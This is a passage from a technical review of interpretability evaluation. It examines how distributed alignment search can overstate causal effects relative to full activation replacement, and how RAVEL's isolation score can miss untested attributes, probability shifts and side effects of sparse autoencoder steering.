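| Along (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| Along (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |

Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives exactly the right output without changing the third entry. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first entry, and the swap adds half of that difference to each of the first two entries. The second entry becomes 2, a value that no input produces, and this changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call the second entry dormant and the first one disconnected. Swapping either entry alone would not change the output, but swapping along a direction that combines them can.

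They found something similar in GPT-2 small, on sentences that name two people, say that one gave something to the other, and stop just before the recipient's name. They used DAS to look for a direction inside the MLP of layer 8 that encodes the order of the two names. Swapping activations along this direction cut the correct name's lead over the other name in the model's raw scores by 46.7%. Swapping the MLP's entire activation increased that lead by 8%. When they dropped the part of the direction that can't affect the rest of the model, the 46.7% effect fell to 13.5%.

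### Is the effect an illusion or a discovery?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion" and argues that a substantiated case would be evidence of causal structure that cruder methods miss. The toy network can be read that way too. It computes $x$ as $x - x + x$, with two routes that cancel each other and a third that doesn't. The last three rows of the table list these routes. Swapping along one direction can reveal the cancelling routes, which swapping the whole state can't.

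Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. For example, Makelov and colleagues regard the direction (0, 0, 1) as the faithful one, but only its component (0, 0.4, 0.2) affects the output. When Wu and colleagues swap along that component, they get an output of 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains.

This counterexample depends on the length of the vector. The formula for a swap requires a direction of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, the swap gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but expect it to make the loss larger. The suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its readable part points the same way. The output depends on only one direction, so the test doesn't separate faithful directions from suspect ones in this network.

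Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are arbitrary, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden state gives the suspect direction the role of the faithful one. Their arguments about real networks are better. They found directions with strong effects even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and such directions can't reveal anything the MLP learned. They also expect this kind of direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of the network, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

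Neither of their real examples would have received a high cause score in RAVEL, however. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often contribute to the same task, so a half-sized effect from one of them matters. In their other example, a direction in the larger GPT-2 XL could make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but they trained and tested it on the same single pair of facts. RAVEL tests features on entities or prompts that weren't in the training data.

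RAVEL also swaps the hidden state rather than the inside of an MLP. Makelov and colleagues consider this safer because everything the network computes at a token is added to that token's hidden state. But even their own example of a faithful direction, which comes from the hidden state, had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Swapping the direction changed the answer in 74.8% of cases, while swapping the entire hidden state at the same place changed it in only 54.8%.

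### How can a part have a larger effect than the whole?

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain such results with their theorem that, to first order, the effects of replacing each perpendicular part of a state add up to the effect of replacing the whole state. In the toy network, the three directions in the table change the output by 4, 4 and −4, and replacing the whole state changes it by their sum, 4. One part can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

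In symbols, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let $w$ be the direction in which the output is most sensitive. Full replacement changes the output by $w\cdot\Delta$, and a swap along a unit direction $d$ changes it by

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

Their smallest example has $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the inputs differ only in the first coordinate, but the output depends on both coordinates.

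| What is swapped | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Along the first coordinate | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| At right angles to that | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The first coordinate is the variable, and swapping it has exactly the same effect as full replacement. The direction halfway to $w$ has a larger effect only because it also moves the second coordinate, which the input never changes. Ranking directions by effect size would place this direction above the first coordinate, even though it describes the variable less accurately.

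For a given pair of inputs, the largest possible effect of one direction, as a multiple of full replacement, depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In the toy network, the angle is about 72°, so the best direction moves the output about 2.1 times as far as it should, to 9.3 instead of 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in real models on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the best direction could move the output about 3.3 times as far as it should.

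### City to language

Whether a method exploits this depends on its training objective. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so it rewards overshooting until the model gives that answer a probability close to 1.

In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz used RAVEL's prompts about the language of a city, limited to two languages, in Llama-3.2-3B. They swapped a single direction in the final hidden state, from which the model computes its next token. Replacing this whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. They measured how far each swap moved the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. Swapping the direction found by DAS moved the log odds further than full replacement did on all 100 test pairs. After ten passes through the training data, the average effect of the DAS swap was 2.75 times that of full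 replacement, close to the 3.01 times for the best single direction they could find.

The pattern held across RAVEL's attributes and fourteen models. In 255 of 270 combinations of task and model, some direction could clearly exceed full replacement, and DAS did so in all 255. Tanyel and Ayvaz then kept the data, the model, the form of the swap and the initial directions the same, and changed only the loss, penalizing the squared distance between the effect of the swap and the effect of changing the input. The typical RAVEL result was then within 3.7% of full replacement, so most of the excess must come from the loss.

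Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess. It shows when a direction works only for the cities in the training data, but a push that works equally well on every city still passes. On RAVEL prompts that weren't in the training data, DAS still exceeded full replacement in 223 of the 224 combinations where a direction could do so.

### What accuracy hides

RAVEL's cause score counts correct answers and doesn't measure how far the output moved. If DAS moves the output further than full replacement does, the score shows the difference only on pairs that full replacement gets wrong. Suppose the log odds start at −3, full replacement raises them to 3, and DAS raises them to 10. Both swaps count as one success. If full replacement instead reaches only −1 and DAS reaches 2, only DAS succeeds.

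At the final hidden state, full replacement is nearly always right, so DAS has little room to be more accurate. Across all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's data sources, DAS had a larger effect than full replacement in 1,103 combinations of task and model. It was significantly more accurate in only 555 of these, and in 317 both methods were right on every pair.

RAVEL intervenes in the middle of the network, where the two methods have more room to differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared them at 18,221 places inside six small models, where a place is one stretch of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than full replacement at 16,489 places. At 8,800 of those, it was also significantly more accurate, with a median accuracy of 0.33 against 0.16 for full replacement. On a benchmark that counts successes, DAS would get credit at these 8,800 places for locating something that replacing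 the complete hidden state doesn't produce.

Much of this excess runs through attention, the mechanism by which one token's computation reads from other tokens. A learned direction can make the last token read more from the swapped token, even where full replacement leaves that amount unchanged. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Replacing the verb's full state at layer 10 moved the model's verdict 9% as far as changing the whole review did, while DAS moved it 86% as far. With attention held at its original values, the DAS figure also dropped to 9%.

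At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although full replacement had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. These places are the closest match to the dormant pathway, since the network passes on almost nothing from them.

### CausalGym, and a check for other benchmarks

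*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of linguistic tasks such as subject-verb agreement, reports high scores for DAS. It scores methods by log odds, so overshooting the effect of full replacement raises a method's score. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by those of full replacement and found that DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high, depending on the size of the model. The methods that don't train on the output rarely exceeded full replacement.

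*CausalGym* includes a control task with arbitrary labels and subtracts the control score to remove the part of a method's score that comes from its ability to learn any mapping it is given. After the subtraction, DAS beat full replacement on the median task at only the two smallest of nine model sizes.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report the effect of full replacement at the same place alongside every learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, researchers should attribute the difference to the training objective and not treat it as evidence about the place. If full replacement has no effect there, they shouldn't conclude that the network uses the place. Repeating the swap with attention held fixed shows how much of the effect runs through attention. Together, these measurements take at most five model runs per test pair.

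The check measures only the size of an effect. In the toy network, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as full replacement, so it would pass, although it works entirely through the dormant entry. Full replacement can also understate a real feature's effect if the source state carries something else that favors the base answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this happened when the subject's noun changed along with its number. DAS exceeded full replacement by about as much when only the number changed, so the noun wasn't responsible. They didn't test RAVEL's Wikipedia sentences, which bring much more unrelated content into the swapped state.

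Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments inside the network also differed from RAVEL's. They mainly used single directions in models of up to about a billion parameters, whereas RAVEL's DAS features were mostly large subspaces in a model with seven billion. The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network than at the final state, and DAS exceeded the theory's predicted maximum at 4,894 places. However, the comparison of effects doesn't rely on the theory, because they measured both effects directly.

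### More flexible maps and unnatural states

DAS can only rotate the hidden state, which limits its ability to produce high cause scores for features the network doesn't use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm. A perfect cause score from an unrestricted map would therefore be no evidence that the network uses the feature. This matters for non-linear featurizers like those in the BlackboxNLP shared task, if they stay non-linear when tested. Allowing only linear maps prevents this extreme case, but DAS can score higher than full replacement even with a single linear direction.

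An unnatural state after a swap can be a sign that the swap is misleading, but it doesn't prove that the feature is wrong, since even a correct swap can create one. In the toy network, the state (3, 2, 1) is recognizably unnatural because the second entry is never 2 on a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares natural states with those produced by DAS, sparse autoencoders and swaps along the average difference between two groups of inputs. All three produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ among themselves. Methods of this kind often reach high accuracy, so a high cause score doesn't imply a natural state.

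A feature can also be real but narrower than its label. Li and colleagues trained a small model to compute "(A and B) or C", and DAS found an early feature for the answer that worked in 78% of swaps. Most of the successful swaps were between inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was simply C. A feature that tracked only C would have done as well on those inputs.

### How much of DAS's lead in RAVEL is suspect?

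Full replacement has no published cause score, but its cause and isolation scores add up to 81 points on unfamiliar entities. DAS averaged 47.7% on cause, so full replacement did better if its isolation score was below about 33%. It very likely was, because PCA, which swaps less of the state, had an isolation score of only 26%. The DAS average is therefore no evidence that DAS exceeded what replacing the whole state can do.

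The comparison is closer on familiar entities. Full replacement's cause and isolation scores add up to 79 points, and DAS averaged 63.5% on cause, so DAS scored higher on cause unless full replacement's isolation score was below about 15%, which is possible but not obvious. These are averages over all attributes, so DAS could exceed full replacement on some attributes in either setting.

DAS's lead over the other learned methods shows that a linear subspace at the entity's last token can control the answer, even for entities that weren't in its training data. This is useful for changing what the model outputs. But the lead doesn't show that the network normally uses that subspace, or that DAS located the attribute more precisely than a method with a lower cause score. Training for isolation as well doesn't remove this doubt, because MDAS keeps the same cross-entropy term for the target attribute,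 which still rewards overshooting.

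## Does a high isolation score show that a feature carries only one attribute?

No. A feature can also score well when it carries attributes that the benchmark doesn't test, when changing it shifts the probabilities of other answers but not the answers themselves, or when changing it has almost no effect.

### Attributes that nobody tested

RAVEL measures the isolation of a feature for a city's country against five other attributes: continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. If the feature also carried the city's currency or climate, its score wouldn't fall, because RAVEL doesn't test those. *MIB* and SAEBench test fewer attributes. A country feature that always changed the latitude, longitude and timezone, but not the continent or language, would have perfect isolation in both benchmarks but score 40% in RAVEL.

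The short list of attributes matters most for MDAS and MDBM, whose training loss covers exactly the attributes in the test. RAVEL holds out entities or prompt templates, but never attributes. A high score therefore shows that MDAS learned to preserve the five attributes in its loss, but an attribute outside the loss could still change. Researchers could check this by training a country feature to preserve four of the attributes and testing whether it also preserves the fifth.

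Coverage also depends on the prompts. RAVEL's isolation prompts are all about the swapped entity, so the score would miss a swap into Paris that also changed the model's answer about London later in the same text. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in model editing, which changes a model's weights to alter a fact. The standard test checks the edited model's answers about related subjects, which should stay the same. The researchers repeated this test with a statement of the edited fact in front of each prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, still ranked the correct answer above the edited one.

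| Editing method | Original prompts | With the edited fact stated first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also gets worse, so the added sentence causes part of the drop. But MEMIT is one point below the unedited model on the original prompts and 23 points below it on the new ones. It is the most specific of the three methods on the original prompts but well behind fine-tuning on the new ones. A weight edit affects every later prompt, while a swap affects only one, so the effect may not be the same size in RAVEL.

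Testing more attributes would help, though no list can be complete. A broader check would swap the feature inside ordinary sentences about the city and compare the model's predictions for all later words with and without the swap. RAVEL already includes Wikipedia sentences that could be used for this. The result would need interpretation, since a correct change of country should also change some of those predictions.

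### Shifts that don't change the answer

The isolation score depends only on the model's top prediction. Suppose that on "People in Paris speak", the model gives "French" a probability of 95% and "Japanese" 1%. Replacing the country feature with the one from Tokyo changes these to 50% and 45%. The top prediction is still "French", so the feature passes, but the log odds of "French" over "Japanese" have fallen from about 4.6 to 0.1. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, the direction that passed both tests halved the other attribute's reading.

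Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give some evidence that this happens in practice. On the original prompts, ROME and MEMIT preserved nearly the same share of answers in GPT-2 XL (76% and 77%). But the KL divergence, which measures how much an edit changes the model's full set of next-word probabilities, was about five times as large for ROME as for MEMIT.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and varied the penalty for disturbing unrelated facts by a factor of 10,000. The two standard scores varied by less than three points across all settings, including the unedited model. Yet with the weakest penalty, the edits changed the most likely next token on about a quarter of the unrelated prompts.

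This result is weaker evidence against RAVEL than it looks. One of the standard scores requires an exact match with a reference answer, and even the unedited model passed only 21% of the time. The other checks only whether the new answer now ranks above the old one. RAVEL is stricter than the second score, and its filtering leaves prompts that the model nearly always answers correctly. Its isolation score is closest to the measure that did detect the damage, which compares the top token before and after the edit. That measure also ranked ten editing methods most consistently across two datasets, with a Kendall's tau of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for KL divergence. So Liu and colleagues' results support comparing a model with its own earlier answers more strongly than they support replacing counts with probabilities.

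Still, a count can't detect the shift in the French and Japanese example. *MIB* already uses a finer measure for one task, in which the model identifies who receives something. This measure compares the gap between the model's raw scores for two names with the gap that the causal model predicts. For isolation, the predicted shift would be zero. Researchers could report how far each swap moves the log odds from the base city's value towards the source city's, as a share of the shift that full replacement produces. If full replacement exactly reversed the log odds in the example, swapping the country feature would have moved them about halfway towards Japanese.

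### Features that hardly do anything

Leaving the model unchanged gives an almost perfect isolation score, and many of RAVEL's highest isolation scores come from features that barely change it. In the Entity setting, seven methods and 23 attributes give 161 features. By a count from Huang and colleagues' tables, 26 of them score at least 90% on isolation. Of these, nine score below 10% on cause and only five above 50%. With familiar laureates, the binary mask's feature for birth year scores 96.9% on isolation and 0.0% on cause.

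Isolation is much more informative when the features being compared have about the same cause score. For the gender of unfamiliar laureates, four methods score between 77.7% and 81.0% on cause, but their isolation scores are 4.3% for PCA, 76.4% for MDBM, 80.8% for DAS and 93.4% for MDAS. MDAS's high isolation score here can't come from a weak feature. For most attributes, the methods differ too much on cause for this comparison, so researchers would have to vary the size of each feature until the cause scores match. They could instead divide the intended effect by the side effects, so that a weak feature doesn't score well merely because it is weak.

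### Do features that look separate also act separately?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used such a ratio, but measured shifts in log odds instead of changed answers. They tested whether features that each seem to represent one concept can also change one concept at a time, and found that the features usually can't.

They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar that labels each sentence with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To make two concepts correlate, they oversampled training sentences that combined, for example, the science domain with positive sentiment. They varied this correlation from 0 to 1 but kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test set.

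The language models were Pythia-70M, which is very small, and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder:

- ReLU autoencoders, the standard design.
- Top-K autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of active entries.
- SpADE autoencoders, which activate entries by their distance from the hidden state and can represent more irregular shapes.
- Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the hidden states of two sentences.

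For comparison, they used linear probes, individual neurons, an untrained autoencoder, and public autoencoders trained on ordinary text.

They first measured how well each method's features matched the labels. The mean correlation coefficient takes the feature that correlates best with each concept value and averages those correlations. Four further measures test how the concepts are spread over the features. One of them, disentanglement, is

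$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij}\log R_{ij}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s predictive importance that goes to concept $j$, and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. It equals 1 if the feature predicts only one concept and 0 if it predicts all of them equally.

| Measure | What it tests | Result for the trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | whether each feature predicts only one concept | high |
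| Completeness | whether one feature is enough to predict a concept | low |
| Informativeness | whether a classifier can recover the concept from all the features | high |
| Explicitness | whether a simple classifier can do so | high |

Features were therefore mostly specific to one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. A probe generally needed about ten features before its performance leveled off. Supervised probes had the highest mean correlation coefficient until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9, and sparse shift autoencoders still scored well at 1.0.

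From these results, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature might fail to change its own concept but would rarely change others. To test this, they took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back. A probe on the model's final layer then measured the change in log odds for every concept value. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$, the selectivity of that feature is

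$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where the sum covers only the values of the other three concepts. Independence is the corresponding ratio for a concept value. It divides the effect of the value's own feature by the total effect that other concepts' features have on it. The table gives the average selectivity before the slash and the average independence after it.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
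|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 / 0.42 | 0.37 / 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.72 |

Every average is below 1, so the side effects typically add up to more than the intended effect. This is partly because each sum covers seven to nine other values. A feature that affected every value equally would score only 0.11 to 0.14. The sums also count some side effects twice, since a shift towards the past tense is also a shift away from the present. But a selectivity of 0.29 means the typical side effect is around 40% to 50% as large as the intended effect. Correlated training data doesn't seem to cause these side effects, because selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons when the correlation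 went from 0.1 to 0.9.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. The features didn't interact, yet each one changed several concepts. Both can be true in a linear model. If concept $j$ in the output depends on the direction $w_j$, then steering along $d_i$ changes it by $w_j\cdot d_i$. The effects of two features add up whatever their directions are, but feature $i$ is selective only if $w_j\cdot d_i$ is near zero for every concept $j$ other than its own.

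This may be because the features that detect a concept in the input aren't the ones that control it in the output. When Mueller and colleagues instead chose features by their estimated effect on the output, the effects grew but selectivity fell slightly.

Steering at five times the highest activation probably creates states unlike those on which the researchers validated their probes. They also steered one feature per concept, although each concept was spread over several. RAVEL's swaps use values from real inputs and can include many dictionary entries, so they may cause fewer side effects. But the experiment shows that a feature can look specific to one concept on the input side and still change several on the output side. RAVEL tests the output, but it would miss any of these side effects that didn't change the top answer.

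### Should the continent stay fixed?

The isolation score can also be too strict. If the model works out a city's continent from its country, editing a faithful country feature changes both answers, which lowers the feature's isolation score.

RippleEdits, the benchmark in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, requires such linked answers to change. It treats location as transitive, so a model edited to place Paris in Japan should also place it in Asia. It also tests that unrelated facts stay the same, which requires handwritten rules for each relation. Not all researchers who edit models agree with this approach. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) describes ripple effects as side effects that editing methods aim to eliminate completely.

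A definition from the theory of linear representations supports the objection to RAVEL. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) calls two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined. Country and language are separable because a French-speaking city in Japan is possible, if unusual, but country and continent aren't, because a city can't be in both Japan and Europe. The theory predicts that steering one concept will leave another unchanged only if the two are separable, so it gives no reason to expect a direction that changes the country but not the continent.

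Huang and colleagues answer that evidence of inseparability "is an insight into how knowledge is structured in the model". They also say that RAVEL is about disentanglement, while RippleEdits considers which facts entail others. This is a good answer for anyone who examines the attributes pair by pair. If every method that changes the country also changes the continent, the model may well derive one from the other.

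A high isolation score is a weaker defense of the ranking. Suppose the hidden state contains a country value from which later layers derive the continent, and also a copy that the model uses only to answer questions about the country. If a method finds the first value, changing it alters the answers about both the country and the continent, which lowers the method's isolation score. A method that finds the copy scores better, even though it has missed the value on which more of the computation depends. MDAS's loss rewards finding the copy. A similar effect could explain why MDAS's isolation score for country improves between layers 8 and 16, since the model may already have worked out the continent by layer 16.

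However, the link between country and continent doesn't explain every low score. DAS's country feature scored 30.1% on isolation for unfamiliar cities. Even if it changed the continent every time, removing the continent from the test would raise its score only to 37.6%. MDAS's country feature scored 82.7%, and changes of continent could in principle account for all its failures, but that is unlikely because country is hard to separate from language.

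Cities that don't fit their country's usual pattern could help distinguish a derived change from a leak. Montreal is in Canada, but its main language is French. Suppose a researcher swaps the country feature from Montreal into Tokyo, then asks the model which language is spoken in Tokyo. If the model answers "English", it has probably derived the language from Canada. If it answers "French", the feature has probably carried over Montreal's own language. The isolation score counts both answers as failures, but only the second is good evidence that the feature contains more than the country.
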